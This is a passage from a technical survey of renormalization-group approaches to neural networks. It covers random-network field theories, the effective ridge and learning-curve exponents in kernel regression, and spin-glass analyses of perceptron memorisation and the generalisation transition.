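For the Ising chain with coupling 1, the formula gives a divergence of 0.24 per original spin after one RG step, 0.31 after two and 0.33 after three. The divergence levels off because the renormalised coupling is by then close to zero, so the final value is the divergence between the original chain and a set of independent spins. The two-dimensional model behaves the same way, except at couplings so strong that the approximation fails.

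They then compared the input layer of random tanh networks with each later layer, with 30 layers for MNIST and 15 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The relative entropy again rose steeply, then levelled off. On MNIST it came within 1% of its final value after roughly 8 to 12 layers, judging by their fitted curves. Training raised the plateau slightly but did not change the curve's shape.

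The resemblance is weak evidence for an RG flow. Any process that settles to a fixed distribution moves away from its starting point and then stops, and Erdmenger and colleagues note that in their networks the change amounts to a Gaussian changing its width. The curves also look alike on either side of the critical point, in the magnet and in the network, so relative entropy does not detect the difference between the two sides that makes RG interesting. The height of the plateau is inconsistent across datasets. As C increases from 1.5 to 3.5, it rises from 0.34 to 0.52 on MNIST but falls from 0.60 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

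The comparison also depends on keeping every layer the same width. When the layers narrowed, the calculated relative entropy could fall and even become negative, because the two distributions no longer covered the same number of variables. Erdmenger and colleagues corrected for this in the magnet with an extra term, but the correction was too complicated for the network, so they kept the layer widths equal. The network therefore removes no units from layer to layer, although removing units is part of the magnet's coarse-graining.

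### Random networks as fields

Another approach defines scale by the distances that already exist between inputs. A network with one output assigns a number to every input, just as a field assigns a number to every point in space, so random weights define a random field. Halverson, Maiti and Stoner developed this view in *Neural Networks and Quantum Field Theory* (2021). An infinitely wide network corresponds to a free field, one without interactions, and finite width introduces interactions. Much of the later work cited in *Neural Network Field Theory and the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (2026) instead uses random networks to construct theories that physicists already study.

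In *Nonperturbative renormalization for the neural network-QFT correspondence*, Erbin, Lahoche and Samary (2021) distinguish two kinds of RG for these fields. In the passive RG, the scale is the resolution of the data, or how finely one can tell inputs apart. The networks stay the same and only the description becomes coarser, as in physics. In the active RG, the scale is the standard deviation σ of the weights.

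A follow-up, *Renormalization in the neural network-quantum field theory correspondence* (2022), explains why σ can play this role. Let p measure how rapidly a component of the random function varies with the input, and let d be the number of input dimensions. For the networks studied there, the strength of each component is proportional to e^(−p²/Λ²), with Λ² = 2σ²/d. When p is small compared with Λ, this is close to Λ²/(Λ² + p²), the standard form for a free field with scale Λ. Doubling σ doubles Λ and halves the distance over which the network's outputs stay similar. The two expressions nearly agree at p = Λ/2 (0.78 and 0.80) but differ widely at p = 2Λ (0.02 and 0.20).

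The active RG departs further from the physical procedure than the passive one. Networks with different σ are different random functions, so the flow describes how the theory depends on a setting the programmer chose, not how one system looks at several magnifications. Erbin, Lahoche and Samary report that numerical checks support their flow equations. Such checks can confirm the mathematics for random networks but cannot show that training follows the same flow.

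### Tests on trained networks

Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, so the independence that all these calculations assume no longer holds. Peraza Coppola and colleagues keep the field picture but take their probability distribution from the randomness of training. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) tracked how far the output distribution departed from a Gaussian as networks learned a rule from examples. Networks that were small relative to the number of examples learned the rule only by becoming clearly non-Gaussian, an important change that a description of the weights before training would have missed.

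In *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) looked for coarse-graining directly. They trained six-layer networks to fill in missing symbols in random sequences and measured each layer's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions its signals occupy. Before training, the rank barely changed with depth, falling from 16.0 to 15.2. After training on sequences in which each symbol depended only on the last few, it fell from 14.4 to 1.7 across the layers. On sequences with longer memory, it stayed between about 8 and 11. They conclude that the network discards irrelevant detail and keeps what the task needs.

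The set-up does not support the second half of that conclusion. The network processes each position separately and receives a blank where a symbol is missing, so it cannot use the neighbouring symbols and can do no better than give the same answer for every blank. Haggi-Mani and Rish acknowledge this. The long-memory network therefore kept information it could not use. They also found that most of the change occurred in one or two layers while the others did almost nothing, and wrote that such a network "does not implement an RG flow, but rather its outcome".

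A sequel, *Relevant and Irrelevant* (Haggi-Mani and Rish, 2026), added attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer combine information from different positions. It treated attention as a small change to the earlier network and examined whether the effects grow or shrink with depth. On long-memory sequences attention lowered the error and reorganised the signals, while on short-memory ones it left the error unchanged. These results fit the labels "relevant" and "irrelevant", but one would expect them without RG too, since attention can help only when other positions carry useful information.

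Haggi-Mani and Rish's formula assumes that attention shifts the fixed point only slightly, and they report that it breaks down for long-memory sequences, where attention matters. It also assumes that every layer applies the same transformation, but trained layers differ. They describe the analogy as imperfect and do not claim universality.

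## Integrating out the modes a network cannot learn

The fullest application of RG to trained networks so far is by Peraza Coppola and colleagues, who take their probability distribution from the noise in training. Their calculation has a partition function, a scale, a rescaling step and predicted exponents, but it covers only very wide networks and small departures from them.

### A distribution over trained networks

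Suppose that each training step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error, shrinks them slightly and adds a small random kick. This procedure, called Langevin training, never comes to rest. After enough steps it visits each setting w of the weights with a fixed probability, proportional to

e^(−L/κ) × e^(−|w|²/2g).

Here L is half the sum of squared errors on the training examples, κ measures the size of the kicks, and g is larger when the shrinking is weaker. This is a Boltzmann distribution with κ as the temperature, so it has a partition function Z.

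The second factor alone describes an untrained network with random weights. If the network is very wide, its outputs for any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A random function with this property is a Gaussian process. Its kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs at inputs x and x′.

The first factor is e raised to a quadratic function of the outputs. Multiplying a Gaussian by such a factor gives another Gaussian, so the trained network is also a Gaussian process, now concentrated on functions that fit the examples. Statisticians call this Gaussian process regression and κ the ridge. The ridge sets how far the fit can deviate from the training examples. Training in this limit is called "lazy" because it changes the output but not the kernel.

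### Which modes a network learns

The kernel also defines a scale. It splits every function into kernel modes, patterns φ_k(x) that are uncorrelated with one another over the data distribution. If the inputs are spread evenly around a circle and the kernel depends only on distance, the modes are sine and cosine waves. The strength λ_k of a mode is the variance of its coefficient across untrained networks, and k numbers the modes from strongest to weakest.

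Let f_k be the coefficient of mode k in the network's function and y_k its coefficient in the target, the function to be learned. If the ridge is large, one can average the energy over all training sets of P examples. The logarithm of the probability of a function is then, up to a constant,

S = −½ Σ_k [ f_k²/λ_k + (P/κ)(f_k − y_k)² ].

Physicists call S the action. Its first term holds each coefficient near zero and its second pulls the coefficient towards the target. No term links different modes, so each has its own average:

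average f_k = y_k × λ_k/(λ_k + κ/P).

The fraction is the learned share of the mode. With λ_k = k^(−2) and P/κ = 10,000 it takes these values:

| Mode k | Strength λ_k | Learned share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 1% |

The network copies strong modes from the target and leaves weak ones near zero. The sentence after this formula in the paper by Peraza Coppola and colleagues mistakenly reverses the two cases.

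They assume power laws for both the kernel and the target, λ_k = k^(−(1+a)) and y_k² = k^(−(1+b)), with a and b positive, and show that a kernel built from the CIFAR-10 photographs has a spectrum of this kind. The half-learned mode, which marks the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes, is then k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+a)). In the table, a = 1.

### Removing modes without rescaling

The formula for the learned share depends only on the ratio P/κ, so it fails for small training sets. Ten examples with a ridge of 0.001 also give P/κ = 10,000, but ten examples cannot determine 100 coefficients. The mistake comes from averaging the energy over training sets, which removes the interference between modes. Modes that are uncorrelated over the whole data distribution still overlap by chance on a finite sample, and this overlap makes them interfere.

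*Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (Howard, Jefferson, Maiti and Ringel, 2024) uses RG to correct for this. It averages log Z, rather than the energy, over training sets. This average is hard to compute directly, so the paper uses the replica trick, which averages the partition function of M identical copies of the system and then lets M go to zero. The resulting action couples the modes.

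They then remove the weakest modes in thin shells. The strengths in each shell add up to δ, which is much smaller than the ridge. They integrate first over the values that the removed patterns take at a random input, treating these as independent Gaussian numbers, and then over the removed coefficients. The remaining modes have an action of the same form, with κ + δ in place of κ. After many shells,

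effective ridge = κ + the sum of λ_k over all removed modes.

An unlearned mode still contributes to the network's output at every input, with a random size whose variance is λ_k. This contribution acts like extra noise in the training data for the remaining modes. The renormalisation flow stops at the first learnable mode, where λ_k equals the effective ridge divided by P.

With λ_k = k^(−2), the strengths of all modes above k sum to about 1/k. The rule then gives these thresholds for three cases with P/κ = 10,000.

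| Examples P | Ridge κ | Threshold mode, original ridge | Threshold mode, effective ridge | Effective ridge at threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 95 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 | 62 | 0.026 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

The correction to the ridge is slight when data are plentiful and the ridge is large, but with ten examples the ridge grows a hundredfold and the network learns about ten modes.

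The correction also changes the learning curve, which is the error as a function of P. Most of the error comes from modes above the threshold. For a target with b = a, Jefferson and colleagues find that the error falls as P^(−a/(1+a)) if the original ridge dominates. With no original ridge, the number of learnable modes is proportional to P and the error falls as P^(−a). For a = 1 the exponents are −1/2 and −1. They call the second calculation a heuristic because it uses the approximation at the edge of its range. For a fixed ridge, the first exponent always applies once P is large enough, because the total strength of the unlearned modes shrinks as P grows. With a = 1 and κ = 0.01, the change from the second exponent to the first happens at around 200 examples.

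The Gaussian assumption about the patterns is reasonable for high-dimensional data, but it fails when one pattern determines another. The ridge then varies with the input, because the removed modes generate more noise for some inputs than for others. Jefferson and colleagues tested this with a kernel that has only two modes, x and x² − 1, for inputs x drawn from a bell curve. The target, x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, is uncorrelated with both, so the standard theory gives an average prediction of zero. Removing the second mode multiplies the squared error at each input by 1 − (λ₂/κ)(x² − 1)², and this weighting makes the target correlate with x. For λ₂ = 0.1 and κ = 400, their formula gives a slope of −0.03 times the learned share of the linear mode. They averaged simulations with 100 examples each and found that the average prediction drifted from zero as the formula predicts when λ₂ was positive, and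 hardly at all when λ₂ was zero. They describe the effect as rather small.

Without a rescaling step, this procedure cannot classify changes to the theory as relevant or irrelevant. Jefferson and colleagues leave that for future work.

### Adding the rescaling

Peraza Coppola and colleagues supply the missing step, starting from the simpler action S. They remove the modes between Λ/ℓ and Λ, where Λ is the highest mode and ℓ is slightly above 1. The modes in S are independent, so removing some does not affect the others. They then relabel mode k as ℓk to restore the original range, and multiply the coefficients by a power of ℓ chosen so that the target keeps its power law.

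Rescaling turns P/κ into (P/κ)ℓ^(1+a). With a = 1 and ℓ = 2, for example, 10,000 becomes 40,000 and the threshold moves from mode 100 to mode 200, which is the same physical mode relabelled. Because P/κ grows under rescaling, it is a relevant parameter, like distance from the critical temperature in a magnet. Well above the threshold, where data hardly matter, the modes follow the kernel's power law and look the same at every scale. The flow through this region ends when the threshold reaches the highest remaining mode, at ℓ = Λ/k_P.

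The choice of rescaling factor could affect the result, as it did when Chen and colleagues merged hidden units. One could instead choose the factor that keeps the first term of S unchanged, but the two conventions agree only when b = a + 1. For other targets, Peraza Coppola and colleagues multiply S by s = ℓ^(b−a−1) and track s as a third parameter.

The exponent of the learning curve then follows from dimensional analysis. At the end of the flow the rescaled action no longer contains P, so P enters only in the conversion back to the original units. This conversion makes the error of the average prediction proportional to P^(−b/(1+a)). Summing y_k² over all modes above k_P gives the same exponent directly, so in the Gaussian theory RG confirms a result that can be derived without it.

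### Why the quartic term has no single scaling dimension

RG becomes more useful when the network is not exactly Gaussian. Peraza Coppola and colleagues add a fourth-power error to the loss, with strength U. If products of four modes average out as they would for random patterns, which they checked on CIFAR-10, this adds to S the term

−U P [ Σ_k (f_k − y_k)² ]².

Finite width produces a term of the same form. This has been shown for a network with one hidden layer and a linear activation function, although U is negative in that case.

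In physics, a coupling normally grows or shrinks under rescaling as a power of ℓ with a fixed exponent, called its scaling dimension, but the quartic term does not have one. Physical interactions are usually local and conserve momentum, whereas this term multiplies the total error, a sum over modes, by itself, so every mode interacts with every other. Within each sum, though, each product pairs two errors from the same mode.

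To treat k as a continuous variable, Peraza Coppola and colleagues spread each mode over an interval of width one, so two errors in the same mode become two errors in the same interval. Relabelling stretches the interval to width ℓ. The average error varies smoothly with k, so an interval ℓ times as wide contributes ℓ times as much. The random part of the error is correlated only at the same k, so stretching the interval adds nothing. The coupling therefore grows as ℓ^(2b) when it acts through average errors and as ℓ^(2b−1) when it acts through fluctuations. With b = 1.2 and ℓ = 2, these factors are 5.3 and 2.6.

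They call the range from 2b − 1 to 2b a scaling interval. A sixth-power term of the same kind has an interval of width two. A coupling is strictly relevant if its whole interval lies above zero and strictly irrelevant if the whole interval lies below zero. They argue that every interaction is relevant unless it contains explicit negative powers of k.

The quartic interaction is relevant for a = 0.2 and b = 0.3, the values used in the simulations. The interval alone, which runs from −0.4 to 0.6, does not show this. Because b is not a + 1, the factor s also changes the size of the fluctuations. Once s is included, the quartic term adds contributions to the ridge term that grow as ℓ^0.6 and ℓ^0.5, faster than the ridge term itself, which grows as ℓ^0.3.

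The full flow combines this rescaling with the effect of the removed modes. Write r for the running value of P/κ, and d and c for the mean and variance of the error in the highest remaining mode. In the case b = a + 1, where s stays at one,

ℓ dr/dℓ = b r + 4ΛPU (d² + c/ℓ)

ℓ dU/dℓ = 2b U − 2ΛPU² (c d² + c²/ℓ).

The first term in each equation comes from rescaling and the second from removing modes. A positive U raises r, which is equivalent to lowering the ridge. Jefferson and colleagues found the opposite, because the two calculations track different effects. Their calculation tracks the random variation in finite samples, which Peraza Coppola and colleagues leave out.

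Because ℓ appears on the right-hand side, the rule changes from one step to the next. The flow therefore has no interacting fixed point of the kind that governs a three-dimensional magnet, where growth from rescaling exactly balances the effect of removing modes. The two effects cancel for r along a line, but that line moves as ℓ grows. At large ℓ the second equation has a solution with constant U, but this U is far too large for an approximation that assumes small U. The equations also omit a six-error coupling that the flow generates.

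### More data brings back the Gaussian process

A relevant coupling grows as the flow moves towards the strong modes, so it has less effect when the flow stops earlier. More data moves the threshold to weaker modes, which stops the flow sooner. Two networks that differ only in U should therefore behave more alike as P increases. Peraza Coppola and colleagues call this a form of universality and compare it with asymptotic freedom, the weakening of interactions at short distances in some particle theories. The underlying fixed point is Gaussian, with both U and P/κ equal to zero.

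The quartic term leaves power-law corrections to the learning curve. To first order in U they have these exponents:

| Part of the error | Gaussian exponent | Exponents of the corrections | Values for a = 0.2, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the average prediction | −b/(1+a) | −2b/(1+a) and −(a+b)/(1+a) | −0.25, corrected by −0.50 and −0.42 |
| Variance of the prediction | −a/(1+a) | −(a+b)/(1+a) and −2a/(1+a) | −0.17, corrected by −0.42 and −0.33 |

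The corrections fall only slightly faster than the main terms. Their ratios to the main terms shrink as P^(−0.25) and P^(−0.17), so after a thousandfold increase in data these ratios are still 18% and 32% of their original values. Peraza Coppola and colleagues point out that a measured learning curve could therefore have a misleading slope over any realistic range of P.

Ordinary perturbation theory gives the same powers of P as the flow. The quartic term multiplies the squared error by itself, so to first order it adds to P/κ an amount proportional to P times the total remaining error. The relative correction therefore shrinks at the same rate as the error. The flow improves the estimate of the correction's size at finite P.

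### What the simulations tested

Peraza Coppola and colleagues checked the theory on a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, and added the quartic error at U = 0.05. They generated random inputs and reshaped them to follow exact power laws with a = 0.2 and b = 0.3. They ran Langevin training for 50 million steps after a burn-in of 20,000 and measured the mean and variance of the error in each mode.

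To predict the error in mode k, they removed every mode above it, solved the flow equations for the new r, and put this value into the Gaussian formula. The result agreed well with the simulation, and better than either the plain Gaussian process or a first-order correction to it. The remaining deviations were mostly near the learnability threshold, where fluctuations matter most. For very weak modes, all the methods give nearly the same predictions.

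A second test concerned hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning the training settings on one system and converting them for a system of another size. They trained a model on 1,000 examples with κ of about 3.98, which puts the threshold at mode 100. Training on 500 examples with the same settings gave larger errors. They then followed the flow from 1,000 modes to 500, undid the rescaling, and used the resulting values of κ and U with 500 examples. The errors now matched those of the larger system over the modes the two systems shared.

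Most of this conversion is simple. In the Gaussian theory only P/κ matters, so halving the examples requires halving κ, to 1.99. Keeping PU fixed requires doubling U to about 0.1, and the flow adjusts both slightly. The recipe works because the ridge is large. It would fail at ten examples, for the reason given in the table of effective ridges, and Peraza Coppola and colleagues acknowledge that it relies on strong regularisation. They also propose a more useful version, which changes a network's width and adjusts the other settings to keep the renormalised action the same, but they did not test it.

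The learning curve from the power-law formulas agrees with the one from a numerical solution of the flow equations above about 1,000 examples for the Gaussian process, and above about a million with the quartic term. This shows that the formulas follow from the flow equations. Both curves are theoretical, though, and neither was checked against simulations, so the corrected exponents still lack an experimental test.

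Chen and colleagues have no comparable derivation, but they did compare their correlation-length exponent with independent data. They repeated their remainder task with seven different divisors and measured how the jump in accuracy changed with the divisor. The resulting estimate was within 3% of the value from their merging procedure. This gives some support to their choice of averaging merged units, though it does not explain why averaging should be right.

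### Where the approximations stop

The theory of Peraza Coppola and colleagues requires weak non-linearity, a power-law spectrum and averaging over data sets. The averaging is the most restrictive requirement for studying memorising and generalising, because averaging the energy gives the same prediction for the training error and the test error. The theory therefore cannot describe a network that fits its examples but fails on new ones. Peraza Coppola and colleagues suggest combining their flow with the replica method to separate the two errors.

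Weak non-linearity keeps the kernel close to its initial form, whereas networks in practice learn new features. The Gaussian fixed point becomes unstable when b is negative, which is when the target's weight lies mostly in weak modes. Peraza Coppola and colleagues note that earlier work on two-layer linear networks found that learning new features changes the exponent for training time also when b is negative. They have not yet compared their exponents with the learning curves of real networks.

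### The same ridge without a flow

The effective ridge can be derived without RG. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) derives it from random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices. A finite training set gives a noisy estimate of the covariances between features, and this noise multiplies the true covariance matrix. A function called the S-transform converts formulas for the noisy matrix into formulas for the true one, changing only the ridge, which it multiplies by a factor.

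For kernel regression with Gaussian features, this factor is 1/(1 − m/P), where m is the sum of the learned shares of all modes. The shares depend on the effective ridge, so one has to solve for both together. With 100 examples, κ = 0.01 and λ_k = k^(−2), m is about 76, the ridge rises by a factor of 4.2 and the threshold lies at mode 49. The sharp cut-off used by Jefferson and colleagues puts it at mode 62. With 1,000 examples the threshold is 92, compared with 95 for the sharp cut-off, and with 10 examples it is 7, compared with 10.

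The two differ because the sharp cut-off counts the full strength of each removed mode and nothing for the modes that remain, while the random-matrix formula counts every mode in proportion to its unlearned share. The random-matrix formula is exact for Gaussian features when the numbers of modes and examples are both large. Jefferson and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work obtained the same kind of effective ridge without a cut-off or a flow. Both methods give the same exponents and, when there is no original ridge, a number of learnable modes proportional to P.

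The power-law learning curves were also known. Atanasov and colleagues credit the exponents to separate papers led by Bahri, Bordelon and Spigler, which built on exact results for kernel regression. In these theories, the exponent depends on how fast the kernel's strengths and the target's coefficients fall off, and the flow reproduces this dependence on a and b. The measured exponents for language models are below 0.1 for both parameters and training text. In the Gaussian formula, this would mean a target with b below about 0.1(1 + a), although language models satisfy few of the formula's assumptions.

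The random-matrix approach is more complete for models that are linear in their trainable weights. It handles a ridge of any size and covers models with a limited number of random features. The factor that multiplies the ridge also determines the gap between training and test error. RG has the advantage once the model contains interactions, because it gives a way to decide which interactions matter and how their effects change with the amount of data. So far it has done this for one kind of interaction.

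### Exact RG as Bayesian inference in reverse

Another approach uses the amount of data as the scale. *The Inverse of Exact Renormalization Group Flows as Statistical Inference* (Berman and Klinger, 2022) starts from the exact RG, which describes coarse-graining by a continuous equation for the whole probability distribution. This equation combines diffusion with drift, like ink spreading in a moving liquid, and diffusion loses information.

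In Bayesian inference, each observation adds information by sharpening a probability distribution over possible models. Berman and Klinger run this process backwards, discarding observations one after another, and show that the model's predictions then also obey a diffusion equation with drift. For example, if one estimates an unknown average from n measurements with a noise variance of one, starting with no prior knowledge, the predicted variance of the next measurement is 1 + 1/n. It grows from 1.01 to 1.1 to 2 as n drops from 100 to 10 to 1. They interpret coarse-graining as this loss of data and inference as its reverse.

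For a wide network, discarding data lowers P/κ. With a = 1, lowering P/κ from 10,000 to 2,500 moves the threshold from mode 100 to mode 50, so the network loses its weakest learned modes first. This flow runs from the process that generated the data to a random network. Jefferson and colleagues point out that the features it preserves longest are therefore the least learnable, whereas their own flow removes those features and keeps what the network can learn. The Bayesian flow also has no rescaling step. In 2024, Jefferson and colleagues knew of no work in this line of research that had analytically predicted how well a network generalises.

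## The boundary between memorising and generalising in spin-glass models

Since the late 1980s, physicists have had models that treat learning as a spin glass. Unlike the flow of Peraza Coppola and colleagues, these models separate the training error from the test error. They show how much data a network needs before it generalises, and in some of them generalisation happens in a single jump.

In *SETOL*, Martin and Hinrichs (2025) write that RG is "particularly suited" to phase boundaries, citing as their example the boundary between memorising and generalising in spin-glass models. They give no argument for this there. Whether they are right depends on what happens at the boundary, which we can work out because these models are simple enough.

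### Weights as spins

The simplest network is the perceptron, which has N inputs, one output and no hidden units. It outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. Its training set has P examples, each labelled +1 or −1, and the ratio P/N is the load. Suppose each weight is also restricted to +1 or −1. A setting of the weights is then an arrangement of N spins, and its energy is the number of training examples it gets wrong. Noisy training at temperature T leads to the Boltzmann distribution over these arrangements, much as Langevin training does for continuous weights. Behrens, Mainali and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical mechanics of deep learning*, set out the same correspondence for deeper networks, with the loss as the energy.

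The training examples act as the couplings between weights. With a squared error, for example, multiplying out (Σ w_i x_i − y)² gives a term w_i w_j x_i x_j for every pair of weights, so an example with random inputs couples every pair with a random sign. Another example may well couple the same pair with the opposite sign.

Three spins can show the effect of such conflicts. Suppose the energy falls by the same amount when spins 1 and 2 agree, when 2 and 3 agree, and when 1 and 3 differ. No arrangement meets all three conditions, and six of the eight arrangements tie for the lowest energy. With thousands of spins, conflicts like this produce a vast number of low-energy arrangements separated by energy barriers, and a noisy search can get stuck in any of these arrangements.

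### How many random labels a perceptron can store

Memorising is easiest to study when no rule connects inputs to labels. If a coin toss decides every label, a perceptron that gets all P labels right has memorised them.

For continuous weights, the mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had solved this problem by 1852, as Kinzel (1997) recounts in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*. If the inputs are in general position, the number of labellings that some perceptron can produce is

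2 × Σ_(i=0)^(N−1) (P−1 choose i), out of 2^P.

A perceptron can produce every labelling of P points in N dimensions when P is at most N, and exactly half of them when P = 2N. As the network grows, this fraction falls more abruptly from nearly one to nearly zero around P = 2N, so the storage limit is a load, P/N, of 2. Kinzel's example has 250 randomly labelled points in 200 dimensions, a load of 1.25, and the chance that no perceptron can separate them is about 4 in 10²³. Elizabeth Gardner reached the same limit in the late 1980s by calculating the volume of weight space in which every label is correct and finding the load at which it vanishes. Her method also works for problems that have no exact count.

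Two-valued weights can store fewer random labels than continuous ones. N such weights have 2^N settings, and each gets all P labels right with probability 2^(−P), so the average number of perfect settings is 2^(N−P). This drops below one when P exceeds N, which rules out any load P/N above 1. The actual limit is about 0.83. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) traces the calculation of this limit to a 1989 paper by Krauth and colleagues and notes that mathematicians had still not fully proved it.

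### Quenched and annealed averages

The gap between 0.83 and 1 comes from the order in which one averages. At a load of 0.9, a typical training set has no perfect setting, but a few have so many that the average number is far above one.

Rare training sets can dominate the average of a partition function that depends on random data. Suppose Z is e^100 for one training set in a thousand and e^10 for all the others. The average of log Z is 10.1, close to the typical value of 10, but the log of the average Z is 93.1 because of the rare sets. Physicists call the average of log Z quenched, because the data stay fixed while the weights fluctuate, and the log of the average Z annealed. In a large network, log Z divided by N is self-averaging, which means it hardly varies from one training set to the next, so its quenched average is accurate for almost every training set.

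The annealed average is much easier to calculate. To get the quenched one, physicists use the replica trick, as Jefferson and colleagues did for kernel modes. It rests on the identity

average of log Z = limit, as n goes to zero, of (average of Z^n − 1)/n.

When n is a whole number, Z^n describes n copies of the network, all trained on the same data. The copies do not interact, but averaging over the data couples them, because copies trained on the same examples tend to have similar weights. The averaged result depends only on the overlaps between pairs of copies. Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Lecture notes perceptrons v1.0*, divide the calculation into four steps, the last of which is a guess about the structure of these overlaps.

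The simplest guess is replica symmetry, in which every pair of copies has the same overlap. It works when the good settings form a single group. If they split into clusters, two copies in the same cluster resemble each other more than two copies in different ones, and the calculation has to allow for replica symmetry breaking. A wrong guess can give an impossible answer. Gardner and Derrida's first replica calculation for two-valued weights gave a storage limit that contradicts the simple count above. Krauth and Mézard instead obtained 0.83 by finding the load at which the log of the number of perfect settings reaches zero.

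### A student and a teacher

Studying generalisation requires a rule to learn. In the teacher-student problem, a second perceptron with hidden weights, the teacher, labels the examples, and the student sees only the inputs and labels. The overlap R is the average product of the student's and teacher's corresponding weights. If the weights are ±1, R = 0 means that half of them match and R = 1 means that they all do.

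The overlap R determines the test error. Each perceptron divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, and the two disagree only on inputs that fall between their boundaries. The angle between the boundaries is arccos R, so for random inputs the test error is arccos(R)/π. This is 50% at R = 0, 33% at R = 0.5 and zero at R = 1.

In 1990 Géza Györgyi and, separately, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (*Learning from examples in large neural networks*) calculated that a student with two-valued weights jumps from imperfect to perfect generalisation. At zero temperature, this happens at a load of about 1.25. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), below this load exponentially many students fit all the examples, and above it only the teacher does. Sompolinsky and his co-authors also found a range of loads in which perfect generalisation coexists with a metastable spin-glass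 state, which is hard to leave even though a better state exists.

Baum and Lyuu proved in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (1991) that above a load of 2.0821, almost certainly no other perceptron agrees with the teacher on every example. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2017) proved the physicists' prediction that the jump to perfect generalisation occurs at a load of 1.249.

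An annealed calculation again overestimates the critical load. The average number of students with overlap R that fit all P examples is the number with that overlap multiplied by (1 − arccos(R)/π)^P. This average becomes vanishingly small for every R below 1 only when the load exceeds 1.45.

| Two-valued weights | Load from the annealed average | Load from the quenched average |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels: no setting fits them all above | 1 | 0.83 |
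| Teacher's labels: only the teacher fits them all above | 1.45 | 1.25 |

Here the annealed average predicts the right kind of transition but at the wrong location. It can fail more seriously when the student cannot reproduce the rule exactly with any weights. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, found that for such rules the annealed average generally predicts the wrong shape for the learning curve, and that the student can have spin-glass phases. SETOL also uses the annealed average, so its predictions could suffer from the same errors, because no real network reproduces the source of its data exactly.

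An algorithm may fail to find the teacher even when there is enough data to identify it. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that solve the two-valued problem, but only outside a window of loads from about 1.0 to 1.5. In its analysis, typical solutions are isolated at every load, and the teacher differs from other solutions only in its test error.

### The jump worked out at high temperature

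The jump is easiest to follow at high temperature, where the calculation doesn't need the replica method. In this limit T and P grow together so that βP/N stays fixed, where β = 1/T. Each example has very little influence, but there are so many that a student's total training error is close to P times its test error, whichever examples it received. The quenched and annealed averages therefore agree.

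The number of students with overlap R is about e^(N S(R)), where S is the entropy:

S(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1+R) ln(1+R) + (1−R) ln(1−R)].

It is 0.69 at R = 0, where most students are, and zero at R = 1, where the only student is a copy of the teacher. (Kinzel prints the bracket with the wrong sign.) Multiplying this number by the Boltzmann factor shows that Z is a sum over R of e^(−N g(R)), with

g(R) = (βP/N) × arccos(R)/π − S(R).

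For large N, the overlap with the lowest g takes nearly all the probability. The error term favours a high overlap and the entropy term a low one. A perfect student always has g = 0. The best imperfect one changes with the amount of data:

| βP/N | Overlap R of the best imperfect student | Its test error | Its g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 45% | −0.456 |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 39% | −0.245 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 33% | −0.062 |
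| 1.7 | 0.58 | 30% | +0.001 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 24% | +0.083 |

At βP/N of about 1.7, the imperfect student's g rises above zero and the perfect student becomes the equilibrium state. The equilibrium overlap jumps from 0.58 to 1, and the test error falls from 30% to zero. Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the boiling of water, because the equilibrium switches from one distinct state to another.

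The imperfect state persists beyond that point. Setting the slope of g to zero gives βP/N = π√(1−R²) × artanh R, and the right-hand side peaks at 2.082 when R = 0.83. Up to that value, a student that starts with random weights can stay imperfect for a time that grows exponentially with N. This maximum matches the load in Baum and Lyuu's theorem to four decimal places.

The jump occurs because a perfect match is a local minimum of g however little data there is. A student that differs from the teacher in one weight out of 10,000 has a test error of 0.0064, but the entropy at that distance is only 0.0010 higher. As R falls from 1, error at first grows faster than entropy, so a barrier always separates the perfect student from the others.

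The barrier disappears when the weights are continuous vectors of fixed length. The entropy becomes ½ ln(1−R²), which falls without limit as R approaches 1 because an exact match occupies no volume. The only minimum of g then satisfies R/√(1−R²) = βP/(πN), and the test error is arctan(πN/(βP))/π. This is 34% at βP/N = 1.7, 10% at 10 and 1% at 100. The error falls smoothly, eventually in inverse proportion to the number of examples, as Sompolinsky and his co-authors reported for continuous weights.

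### Jumps with continuous weights

Learning can be abrupt even in networks with continuous weights. In *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines*, Schwarze and Hertz (1993) studied networks whose hidden units vote on the output. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of weights, they found a sudden drop in the test error for both continuous and two-valued weights.

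*Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (Benatti, Gharahi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a boundary between memorising and generalising in the strict sense. It replaces the sign of the weighted sum h with the sign of sin(λh) in both the teacher and the student. This divides the inputs into parallel stripes with alternating labels, and the stripes narrow as λ grows. The model comes from quantum computing, but an ordinary computer can simulate it, and the effect is due to the stripes alone.

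The student learns smoothly up to λ = 1.94 and in a jump above that. At λ = 3 and a load of 3.21, the overlap rises from 0.006 to 0.97 and the test error falls from 49.999% to 19%. The student fits every training example on both sides of the jump, so below it the student has memorised its data and learned almost nothing about the rule. Narrower stripes make this worse, although they also let the student store more random labels.

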